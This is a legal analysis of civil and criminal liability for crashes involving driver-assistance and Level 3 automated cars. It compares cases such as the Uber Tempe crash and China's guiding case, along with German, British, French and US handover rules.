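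Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Its introductory recitals include in this the behaviour of a machine's user who loses concentration, an example close to that of a distracted driver. Under the recitals, warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Much of Tesla's argument in Florida would therefore have less force in Europe. Manufacturers can still plead the state of the art in most member states, but they must show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, not just that their competitors did the same.

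The rules on evidence address a problem in both *Benavides* and the BlueCruise investigations, where the maker held most of the data. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed independently, and a European court could use the presumptions to keep such uncertainty from defeating a claim.

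The directive also divides fault differently. If the injured person was careless, the court may reduce or refuse compensation, so a distracted driver who sues the maker still risks losing some or all of the claim. But carelessness by a third party does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. On the findings in *Benavides*, a European maker would owe the two victims full compensation and would then have to recover the driver's share from him. The sums would probably be much smaller, because the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, and European courts usually award less for pain and grief.

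In Europe, the driver's compulsory motor insurance will often pay the victim first. The insurer may then be able to claim against the carmaker in the victim's place. Many disputes over a distracted driver and a permissive design are therefore likely to be between the insurer and the carmaker.

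## When the person in the driver's seat commits a crime

A criminal jury can only convict or acquit the driver. It can't divide fault as the Miami civil jury did in *Benavides*, where it put 67 percent on the driver and 33 percent on the carmaker. Evidence that the car was badly designed helps a driver facing prosecution only if it weakens something the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil claim. A convicted driver also has to serve the sentence personally, whereas an insurer or a carmaker can pay civil damages on the driver's behalf.

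### What prosecutors have to prove

When someone dies in a crash, prosecutors usually have to show that the defendant was driving or in control of the car, that the defendant was careless or reckless to the degree the offence requires, and that this caused the death.

At Level 2, there is rarely any doubt that the defendant was driving. American courts have faced similar arguments about cruise control. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey court held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it. In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas court upheld a speeding conviction even though the driver blamed a stuck cruise control, because he had chosen to switch it on. A Level 2 system also steers, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct the car, so the same reasoning applies. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, so the comparison is weaker.

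How careless a driver must have been to be liable depends on the offence. *The Google Made Me Do It* (Westbrook, 2017) gives an example from Michigan's vehicle code, under which a driver who fails to stop at a flashing red signal owes up to $100 plus costs, whether or not they noticed the signal. Charges over a death normally require more fault than that. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person is reckless if they know about a serious and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. They are criminally negligent if they fail to notice such a risk and that failure is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done.

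A driver who sincerely trusted the car's automation may not have known there was a risk, which is an answer to a charge of recklessness. That trust is an answer to a charge of negligence only if a reasonable person might have trusted the car as much. But a prosecutor could use the car's records to prove that the driver knew of the risk. George McGee's Tesla, for example, had disabled Autopilot 23 times because he was inattentive.

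To prove causation, the prosecution has to show that a careful driver would have avoided the death. If a hazard appears so late that anyone would have hit it, the driver's inattention made no difference. The car's failure is not usually a defence, since a death can have more than one cause and the driver was there to catch such failures. But the failure makes timing more important, and experts may have to work out what an attentive person could have done in two or three seconds.

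### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber test car

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel, watch the road and intervene.

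Streaming records showed that the television programme *The Voice* had been playing on Vasquez's phone for about 40 minutes. A camera in the car recorded her looking down 166 times in the last 21 minutes and 48 seconds, for a total of 6 minutes and 47 seconds, or 31 percent of the time. She looked at her lap for 5.3 seconds, looked up half a second before the crash and braked only after it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been checking system messages on the centre console and not using either of her phones.

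There was also evidence against Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour, and had not designed the system to alert the operator. The company had also cut the crew from two people to one, and some employees had warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert.

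Causation was open to argument. Tempe's police chief at first suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid, but the department later called it "entirely avoidable". Police estimated that 85 percent of drivers would have seen Herzberg from 143 feet (44 metres) away. At 43 mph (69 km/h), the car covered that distance in 2.3 seconds, and it needed about 27 metres to stop once the brakes were on. To stop in time, a driver would have had to brake within 0.9 seconds of her becoming visible, which is faster than most people react to a surprise. But according to the police, Vasquez could have braked at least 0.57 seconds sooner, which would have given Herzberg time to get out of the way without the car having to stop completely.

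In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* describes her conviction as an "undesignated felony", a category that an Arizona court can later reduce to a misdemeanour. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the plea left the argument about timing unresolved.

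Vasquez had less excuse than a car owner for trusting the system, but also less control over the conditions in which she used it. Watching the road was her whole job, Uber had trained her for it, and she knew the car was a prototype. An owner has usually bought a finished product, perhaps after seeing advertisements that praised it. But an owner can switch the system off, choose when to drive and stop when bored, whereas Uber set Vasquez's shifts, removed her colleague and decided which of the car's safety functions would work. An employer with that much control arguably shares the blame for a lapse that those conditions made likely. Uber also described the vehicle as Level 4, which needs no human intervention in its finished form, so her duty to intervene came from the test arrangement. Her conviction is weak evidence of how a court would treat an owner who trusted a car on sale to the public.

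### Kevin Aziz Riad and the Tesla in Gardena

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot was on. A Tesla engineer testified at a preliminary hearing that the car had detected a hand on the wheel, but that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash.

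Prosecutors charged Riad with two felony counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. (JURIST calls the charge negligent homicide, the name of the Arizona offence.) He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

Causation was simpler than in Tempe, because anyone watching the road had time to see that the motorway was ending and a traffic light was ahead. Riad's state of mind was harder to establish. The felony requires gross negligence, which in California means acting so recklessly that a reasonable person would have recognised a high risk of death or serious injury. A driver with a hand on the wheel, in a car that has just steered itself along a motorway, may expect it to slow down. A jury could have found this expectation foolish without finding it grossly negligent, but Riad's plea meant that no jury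 had to decide.

The JURIST article is by William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety. They consider both prosecutions consistent with the few existing precedents, but argue that prosecutors ignored the "very real problem of automation complacency". They suggest that this complacency may have helped both defendants avoid prison. That is possible, but a plea that avoids a trial is often enough to earn a lighter sentence.

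### The BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia

The driver of the Ford Mach-E that killed two men on Interstate 95 in March 2024 surrendered to Pennsylvania State Police that September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman who used hands-free driving system in fatal DUI crash on I-95* (2024) lists charges including homicide by vehicle, vehicular manslaughter and drunken driving. Police allege she was speeding under the influence of alcohol and marijuana, according to FOX 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2*. Her lawyer, Zak Goldstein, said she was devastated by the deaths and was presumed innocent. No outcome appears to have been reported.

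Most of the case against the driver would be the same if she had been steering, because it rests on evidence that she was drunk and speeding. The defence could point to the cars stopped in her lane and to the failure of Ford's system to detect them. But a driver at the speed limit would have had more time to see them, so the speed alone may be enough to establish causation.

Distraction would be harder to prove, because the car recorded her as attentive and the NTSB concluded only that she was "probably" using a phone. A probable finding is enough for a safety investigation but not for a criminal conviction. Prosecutors may not need to prove distraction if they can prove that she was drunk.

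### Drunk drivers and "actual physical control"

Drunk driving is an offence even if nobody is hurt and the car stays in its lane. Many American states apply the offence to anyone who drives or is in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while intoxicated, so that police can step in before the car moves. Florida's standard jury instruction defines the phrase as being in or on the vehicle and being able to operate it, whether or not the person is doing so. Someone asleep at the wheel of a parked car with the keys in their pocket may meet that definition, although states differ on how much the keys, the engine and the choice of seat matter. California's law is narrower. The state's Supreme Court held in *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991) that a person is driving only if they make the vehicle move, though a slight movement is enough.

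Either kind of law covers a drunk person using a Level 2 system, because they have set the car moving, are sitting at the controls and can override the system at any time. A sincere belief that the car was in charge does not help them, because drunk-driving laws generally don't require the prosecution to prove what the driver believed. Michigan's offence mentions no mental state, as Westbrook points out, but courts there look for signs of what the legislature intended before convicting someone without proof of one.

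The case is less clear at Level 3, where the person may legitimately be watching a film. Under a definition like Florida's, they are still in actual physical control because they are in the seat and can take the wheel. It is more useful to ask whether legislatures should change that rule.

The argument for a defence is that a drunk person using a Level 3 system is probably less dangerous than the same person steering. A law that punishes both equally gives someone who has decided to drive home drunk no legal reason to switch the system on. But a Level 3 user has to be fit to take over, and alcohol made takeovers slower and less steady in the experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues. Approved systems work only on certain roads, so a drunk owner would still have to steer to and from the motorway. A defence could also tempt people to drive who would otherwise have taken a taxi.

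Stopping the car when nobody responds reduces the danger but does not remove it. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on a man from Jiangsu, in eastern China, who fell asleep drunk with a driver-assistance system on. The car covered more than 100 kilometres before it stopped in a motorway lane and caused a rear-end collision that injured several people. A Level 3 car may also have to stop in its lane if it cannot reach a hard shoulder. Being drunk in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car should therefore remain an offence. A legislature could reasonably set a lower penalty for people who never touched the controls, although few journeys would qualify while the systems are limited to motorways.

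### China's guiding case

China's highest court has ruled on a case in which a drunk man was not in the driver's seat. The defendant, surnamed Wang, switched on his car's assisted driving after drinking, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. He had fitted an illegal device that imitated a hand gripping the wheel, so that the car would not detect his absence. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that he received one month and 15 days of criminal detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580) for dangerous driving.

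On 13 February 2026, the Supreme People's Court published Wang's case as one of five "guiding cases" on road safety. A court in Zhejiang province had convicted Wang the previous September, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog that follows the court, quotes a former judge who calls guiding cases "de facto binding". Lower courts should refer to them when the facts and legal issues are similar. MLex's *China 'guiding case' sets criminal liability for intoxicated drivers using assisted driving* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court had not previously set out how to decide criminal liability when an assistance system was on.

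Shangbao (2026) says the central issue was whether Wang could be guilty of dangerous driving when he was not physically controlling the car. *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability* (Cao, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning in English. The court said that an assistance system cannot replace the driver as the main operator, and that a person who switches it on is still performing the driving task and remains responsible for safety. It said that someone who also uses an unauthorised device to evade monitoring is still the driver, "even if they are not physically controlling the vehicle at the time".

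This must be right for a Level 2 car, because otherwise people could escape liability by moving to the passenger seat, which makes the car more dangerous. If Wang had driven any distance before he moved across, the court could have decided the case on narrower grounds, since that stretch alone would have been an offence. Its broader ruling also covers people who never steer.

The point could arise in many prosecutions, since dangerous driving was the most common charge in China's first-instance criminal courts in 2025, with about 232,000 cases concluded, according to *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature. The report repeats that drunk drivers who switch on assisted driving are still criminally liable. Courts have since dealt with similar defendants. In June, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the case of a man named Qiu, who had a blood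 alcohol level of 126 milligrams per 100 millilitres, or about 0.13 percent. He had decided against hiring a driver because he thought his Level 2 system would get him home safely. He fell asleep on an expressway, and the car stopped itself when he did not respond.

The ruling does not settle who is responsible in a Level 3 car. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) says human drivers keep primary responsibility "until full autonomy is achieved", which would include Level 3, but the court's quoted statements concern assisted driving. China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a draft revision of China's road traffic law would instead make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while an autonomous-driving function was on. Cars with only driver assistance would remain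 under the ordinary rules.

*Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, in Newly Possible's unofficial translation, contains a general ban on driving after drinking, but its chapter on autonomous vehicles does not mention alcohol. A court would have to decide whether a drunk person was "driving" while a Level 3 system was doing all the driving. The draft defines an automated car as one that performs the whole driving task "on behalf of the driver", which suggests that there is still a driver to punish.

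### Crimes while a Level 3 system drives

Suppose a sober person is reading in a Level 3 car when it runs a red light and kills someone. In JURIST, Widen and Koopman raise three questions about such cases and think legislatures should answer them before a court has to.

The maker's description of the system does not settle who is responsible. Even if a carmaker tells customers that they can look away, a court could still hold the person in the seat criminally liable for what the car does, as courts did with Vasquez and Riad. Mercedes's promise to accept liability for Drive Pilot could not prevent this. A defendant who followed the maker's instructions on a permitted road would have a good answer to a charge of negligence, since a reasonable person might have done the same. That answer is less useful against offences such as speeding, for which the prosecution may not have to prove any fault.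 Some legislatures have instead given the person in the seat statutory immunity.

Widen and Koopman's second question is whether the person becomes liable as soon as the car asks them to take over, or only after a grace period. They mention the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, but the regulation does not make that a deadline for the person. Treating it as one would produce odd results. Someone who saw a stationary lorry two seconds after the request but kept watching a film could not be prosecuted for a crash at nine seconds. A tired person who responded at once but still did not understand the traffic after eleven seconds might be guilty. UDV's experiment suggests that many tired people would be in that position.

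Widen and Koopman also point out that a car might ask for help when the situation is already hopeless. A court could decide all these cases by asking what a reasonable person would have done after that particular request. This test would be fairer than a fixed period, but drivers would not know in advance how long they had to respond.

The third question is whether the maker should be criminally liable when the person is not. Widen and Koopman give the example of a car that exceeds the speed limit by enough to make the speeding a felony and never issues a takeover request. American prosecutors can charge a company, but they must show that people within it had the necessary state of mind, because software has none. In a discouraging precedent, an Indiana jury in 1980 acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire after a rear-end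 collision.

Westbrook proposes dividing responsibility by type of offence. The human operator would remain liable for minor infractions and for crimes that require no guilty state of mind, but could seek reimbursement from the maker for the second group. Makers could face charges of negligent homicide, depending on the facts. Westbrook designed the scheme for fully self-driving cars. It suits someone reading at the wheel of a Level 3 car less well, because the maker can reimburse a fine but the driver would keep the criminal record.

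### Whether people blame the driver too readily

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone held responsible for an outcome over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

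Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Many accounts of it stressed operator error, although the control room had given the operators misleading information. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised.

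Vasquez's case partly fits the idea. She was the only person charged, although Uber had disabled the emergency braking and left her to watch alone. But she could have looked up, and if she was watching a television programme, she gave up control she had. Uber's failings are a reason to ask why prosecutors cleared the company, but they do not show that Vasquez was innocent.

Two groups of researchers have tested how the public assigns blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either one could be a human or a machine, which gave four combinations. In each crash, either the main driver acted correctly and the second wrongly intervened, or the main driver made a mistake and the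 second failed to correct it.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes and one was a machine, they blamed the machine less. In the typical Level 2 crash, both make mistakes, since the machine drives wrongly and the human fails to correct it. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in automated cars and that national regulation might work better than leaving safety standards to lawsuits.

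In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility for a crash among the driver, the car and its manufacturer, and to judge how able the driver had been to avoid it. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to respond, but they still blamed the driver most. Simply telling a jury that people are bad at supervising machines may therefore help the defence less than a lawyer would expect.

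People's ratings of short imaginary cases may not predict verdicts well. Jurors hear weeks of evidence, including evidence about the maker's conduct, and must apply legal definitions. The Miami jury put most of the fault on the driver, as these experiments would predict, but it also reacted strongly against Tesla by awarding punitive damages. The experiments may be more relevant to decisions made before a trial, when police and prosecutors have a phone record within days but no access to the car's software.

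### Guilt for becoming unable to react

A driver who cannot respond at the last moment may still be guilty of getting into that position, which is a good reply to the complaint that courts punish drivers for crashes they could not avoid. Criminal courts have long reasoned this way. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a man who lost control of his car during a seizure and killed four children, because he knew he was prone to seizures and still chose to drive alone.

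The same reasoning applies to a driver who falls asleep. In October 2026, the California Highway Patrol released video of a Tesla hitting one of its patrol cars and injuring two people. The driver said he had been asleep with the car on self-driving, according to Viviani (2026) in *Dashcam*. Even if true, his account is closer to a confession than a defence, for the same reason that sleep rarely excuses a driver in a civil case.

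How well the reply works depends on what the driver did earlier.

| Why the driver could not respond | Earlier choice | Strength of the case for guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Using a phone at Level 2 | Picking it up | Strong |
| Alcohol | Drinking before the trip | Strong at Level 2 and Level 3 |
| Sleep | Carrying on while drowsy | Usually strong |
| Known illness | Driving against medical advice | Strong |
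| First, unexpected seizure | None | None |
| Attention that faded during a dull drive | Using a lawful system as intended | Weak |
| Expecting the car to brake | Trusting the system | Depends on what the driver knew |

Prosecutors have the hardest case when the driver's attention has faded. The driver's only earlier choice was to switch on a legal product and use it as its maker recommended, and the product caused much of the inattention. Criminal negligence also requires a gross departure from normal care. In the track test by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle despite reminders, so it is hard to call the same mistake a gross departure from how ordinary people drive.

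However, a driver whose car has repeatedly switched off its assistance because they were not watching the road can no longer say that the lapse took them by surprise. As cars get better at detecting inattention and warning drivers about it, it will become easier to convict drivers who ignore the warnings.

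## When the law moves responsibility during a Level 3 handover

A person reading a book in a Level 3 car has no duty to watch the road. That changes during a handover, and legislatures disagree about when. The table shows when the person in the driver's seat again becomes responsible, under traffic or criminal law, for how the car drives.

| Place | When the person becomes responsible again |
|---|---|
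| Germany | When the car asks or trouble is obvious, and the person culpably delays taking over |
| United Kingdom (not yet in force) | When the person takes over, or when the time allowed after the request runs out |
| France | The same, or when the person ignores the police or an emergency vehicle |
| Florida | When the system is no longer on |
| California | The person is the operator throughout |

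### Germany: no fixed number of seconds

Germany legalised Level 3 driving on 21 June 2017. Until shortly before then, it had to be considered unlawful or at least legally doubtful, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The current rules are in sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026.

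The Act lists what the system must be able to do in section 1a, rather than using the SAE levels. The system must handle the whole driving task, obey the traffic rules and let the driver override it at any time. It must also recognise when the driver needs to take over and signal this early enough. A person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while the car steers.

Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided they stay ready to perceive a reason to take over. They have such a reason when the car issues a takeover request, or when they notice, or obvious circumstances should have made them notice, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

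In either case the driver must take over *unverzüglich*, which in German civil law means without culpable delay, though it is usually translated as "immediately". This allows the time a conscientious person needs to put down a laptop, look up and take the wheel. The duty begins with the request, and whether a driver has broken it after four seconds or eight depends on the reason for the delay.

This flexibility drew criticism while the bill was going through parliament. According to a Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, complained that it shifted the remaining risks heavily onto the driver. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016) that the draft defined neither a timely request nor "intended use". The lack of a definition of intended use matters because the driver may use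 the system only as intended, and the manufacturer writes the description of that use.

An injured person can mostly ignore these questions. Under section 7, the car's keeper (usually its owner) must pay for deaths, injuries and damage that the car causes in operation, whether or not anyone was careless. The main exception is "force majeure", the term used in the official English translation, juris' *Road Traffic Act*, and it would not normally cover a fault in the car's own software. When an automated driving function caused the harm, liability is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary limits.

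The driver is also liable, unless the harm was not their fault. An injured driver probably cannot claim under the keeper's strict liability, because section 8 excludes people who were active in operating the car. A driver injured while lawfully reading a book would then have to sue the maker or rely on their own accident insurance.

### The British user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of user-in-charge, a person who sits in an authorised car, in a position to control it, while its self-driving feature drives. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 system fails that test because its safety depends on the driver watching.

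Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge the person in the seat if the car speeds or runs a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for the car's driving, and the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction.

The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the time allowed for answering it the "transition period". The government must set requirements designed to make the period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and to keep the car driving safely in the meantime. The Act does not specify a number of seconds. The car must signal again when the period ends and deal safely with any failure to respond.

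The immunity lasts until the handover period ends. Someone who takes over sooner becomes an ordinary driver at that moment. They keep the immunity for the consequences of what the car did beforehand, unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The immunity does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, and for other purposes the law treats a user-in-charge as the driver. A drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge therefore breaks the law however well the car drives. But the immunity does cover several existing offences that the Act classes as being about the way a car is driven, apparently including causing death by careless driving while drunk. Oddly, a drunk user-in-charge whose car killed someone could then be guilty of drink-driving but not of causing the death.

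The ban on using a handheld phone at the wheel also seems to still apply, so a user-in-charge could lawfully read a book but not a message on a handheld phone. The Act lets ministers change such rules. It also covers a user-in-charge who leaves the driving position, as Wang, the Chinese defendant, did when he moved to the passenger seat. That person keeps a driver's legal duties until someone else takes the role or the feature is off.

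Most of this scheme comes from a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The commissions agreed with SAE International that the person must be receptive to a takeover request, but they did not accept that the person should also have to respond to events such as a burst tyre when the car gives no alert. They reasoned that people who are not monitoring the road cannot be relied on to notice and understand such events, and that a car should not count as self-driving if it is safe only when its occupant does so.

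Compensation depends on a different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the people harmed, and can then try to recover the money from the maker or anyone else at fault. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unlike a German driver relying on the keeper's liability. They lose that right if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was inappropriate to do so. The insurer may refuse or limit payment if the insured person failed to install software updates they knew, or should have known, were critical to safety.

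### How much of the British Act is in force

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but only its general provisions, in Part 7, took effect that day. Ministers are bringing in the rest in stages. The table shows the position in mid-2026.

| Provisions | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Authorising cars; transition demands | Not in force |
| Sections 46 to 54 | User-in-charge; new driving offences | Not in force |
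| Sections 55 and 56 | Tampering with driving software; fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Part 3 | Police powers and investigations | Not in force |
| Most of Part 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Section 78 | Protected marketing terms | Regulations apply from 7 January 2027 |

A person in the driver's seat in Britain has no statutory immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that consultation on a draft was due to run until 9 September 2026. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau gives 2027 as the target for implementing the Act.

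The marketing rules will affect Level 2 first. From January, companies may not use "self-driving", "autonomous" or "drive itself" to advertise a car to British customers unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself.

### France, Florida and California

France adopted its rules in an April 2021 ordinance that took effect no later than September 2022. The driver is not criminally responsible for offences that result from the car's manoeuvres while an automated system is in control and the driver is using it within its conditions of use. The driver must always be fit and in position to answer a takeover request. Responsibility returns to the driver when they take over, or when the transition period ends without a response.

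The French driver has one duty even without a takeover request, which is to obey police instructions and give way to emergency vehicles. Someone reading at the wheel must still react to a siren, for example. Under the British Act, by contrast, an officer may direct the car itself, which can either comply or issue a transition demand and pass the instruction on.

France also goes further than Britain by making the manufacturer a possible defendant. While the system is driving within its conditions of use, the manufacturer can be criminally liable for unintentionally causing death or injury if prosecutors prove it was at fault. This partly answers Widen and Koopman's question of who should face charges when the person in the seat does not.

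Florida has a simpler rule: since 2019, its traffic code has treated an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged. The definition covers any system that can do the whole driving task within its limits, so it includes Level 3 but not the Level 2 Autopilot in *Benavides*. The rule provides no transition period, so on its wording a person who ignores a takeover request is still not the operator while the system stays on. But the rule applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a court could well hold that a drunk person at the wheel is still in actual physical control. The rule also doesn't stop an injured person from suing the occupant for negligence.

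California's vehicle code takes the opposite approach and defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot in California, so a customer could use the system as Mercedes intended and still be the operator when the car broke a traffic law.

### What Mercedes promised

Around the launch of Drive Pilot in 2022, Mercedes representatives told journalists that the company would accept responsibility for crashes while the system was driving. Mercedes appears to have made this promise in interviews and press statements rather than in a published contract, so its exact limits are uncertain. By those accounts, it covered civil liability and applied only if the driver used the system as intended and took over when asked.

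In the United States, Drive Pilot was intended for use only on approved motorways with clear lane markings, in moderate to heavy traffic, in daylight and clear weather, and away from roadworks. The driver's face also had to be visible to the camera. The system was designed not to operate outside these conditions, so a customer was most likely to lose the benefit of the promise by ignoring a takeover request.

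Mercedes's promise to accept responsibility changed less in Germany than it seemed to, because the keeper's insurer would pay most victims anyway and Mercedes was already liable for defective products. But if a carmaker accepts responsibility for every crash with the system on, the insurer doesn't have to prove a defect to recover what it had paid. Disputes would be most likely over crashes a few seconds after a takeover request, since Mercedes could argue that the driver had responded too slowly.

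### One crash under German and British law

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway. Its driver is sober, awake and reading a novel, as the law allows. A van has broken down ahead in the same lane, and the car's sensors never identify it. The lane markings also end near the van, and the car may or may not detect this in time to issue a takeover request. The driver never takes over, and the car hits the van, injuring the person inside.

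In the first version, the car hits the van before making any request. In the second, it hits the van 4 seconds after a request, having travelled another 100 metres. In the third, the car waits 10 seconds after the request, the normal minimum under UN Regulation 157, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared for 2 seconds before hitting the van at about 60 km/h. For Britain, the example assumes that sections 46 to 54 are in force and that the car's authorisation sets a transition period of 10 seconds.

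| Impact | The driver in Germany | The user-in-charge in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | Not at fault, unless something obvious should have alerted them | Immune |
| 4 seconds after the request | Not at fault if still getting ready; at fault if they saw the van and did nothing | Immune either way |
| 12 seconds after the request | At fault, unless they had a good reason for the delay | No longer immune, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |

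The person in the van should receive compensation in all three versions. In Germany, the car's keeper is liable even if not at fault. In Britain, the car's insurer pays under the 2018 Act in the first two versions. In the third, the insurer might argue that the car no longer counted as driving itself, but ordinary motor insurance would then cover the negligence of the person at the wheel.

The two laws differ most 4 seconds into the handover. People who have been reading often need about that long to respond, so a German court could easily accept that this driver's delay was not culpable. A driver who looked up after one second, saw the van and went back to the novel would have no such excuse in Germany, but would still be immune from prosecution for a driving offence in Britain. The British government chose legal certainty over the ability to punish such drivers, who are probably rare because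 ignoring the danger would usually put them at risk too.

In the third version, the person who failed to take over may still have immunity in Britain, even though the deadline has expired. The car has to deal safely with that situation, and it seems not to have done so, because it drove into a stationary van. If the car's failure breached the authorisation requirements and caused the crash, section 48 preserves the immunity. Without the immunity, prosecutors would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving. They would need to rely on the person's failure to respond, because the Act does not let them attribute the car's behaviour to someone who did not bring it about.

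### A driver who is asleep or cannot hear the alert

A German driver who falls asleep breaches the duty to stay ready to perceive, even before any takeover request, but is not responsible for every crash. If the car gives no warning and nothing obvious is wrong, a driver who was awake but reading would also have hit the van, so sleep did not cause the injury. If the warning comes 4 seconds before the crash, the court would have to ask whether this driver would have braked in time if awake. With 12 seconds of warning, an awake driver would almost certainly have done so.

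In Britain, a user-in-charge who falls asleep is in the same legal position as one who is reading for the whole transition period. Part 2 of the Act contains no specific offence of sleeping, and the user-in-charge is immune from dangerous and careless driving charges because the Act classes these as offences about the way the car is driven. When the period ends, a prosecutor could argue that falling asleep was careless. The Act therefore relies on the car to prevent or detect sleep, which the availability checks in Regulation 157 do only roughly. The French duty to stay constantly fit to respond addresses sleeping more directly.

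A deaf person can hold a car licence in both countries. Suppose a deaf driver is reading, and the visual and vibrating alerts have failed, leaving only a chime. The German Act requires a signal that the driver can perceive, and a driver who could not hear the chime has not culpably delayed. The outcome might change if the driver had seen earlier that the display had failed, because a system that cannot show its warnings may be an obvious reason to take over.

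British law protects deaf drivers more explicitly. The government must aim to make transition demands perceptible to anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, with particular regard to people with disabilities. The user-in-charge's immunity ends only after a demand that met the authorisation requirements. If those requirements include a visual or vibrating signal and the car only chimes, the deadline for taking over never starts, even for a user who can hear. A manufacturer would therefore gain little by blaming a disabled driver for missing an alert unsuited to their disability.

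### Hazards the car never announces

British and German rules assign responsibility differently when the car fails without alerting the driver. In Britain, a user-in-charge has no duty to respond to a hazard that the car has missed, so the insurer and the company behind the system bear the consequences. In Germany, the driver bears some of them if the problem was obvious.

It is hard to say in advance what would be obvious to a driver who is reading a novel. A burst tyre probably counts as obvious, and several other drivers sounding their horns might too. A stationary van in full view would be obvious to anyone looking at the road, but section 1b allows the driver to look elsewhere. If courts treated everything visible through the windscreen as obvious, they would in effect require the driver to watch the road and so cancel that permission. The sensible reading is that a circumstance has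 to be obvious to a driver who is lawfully doing something else.

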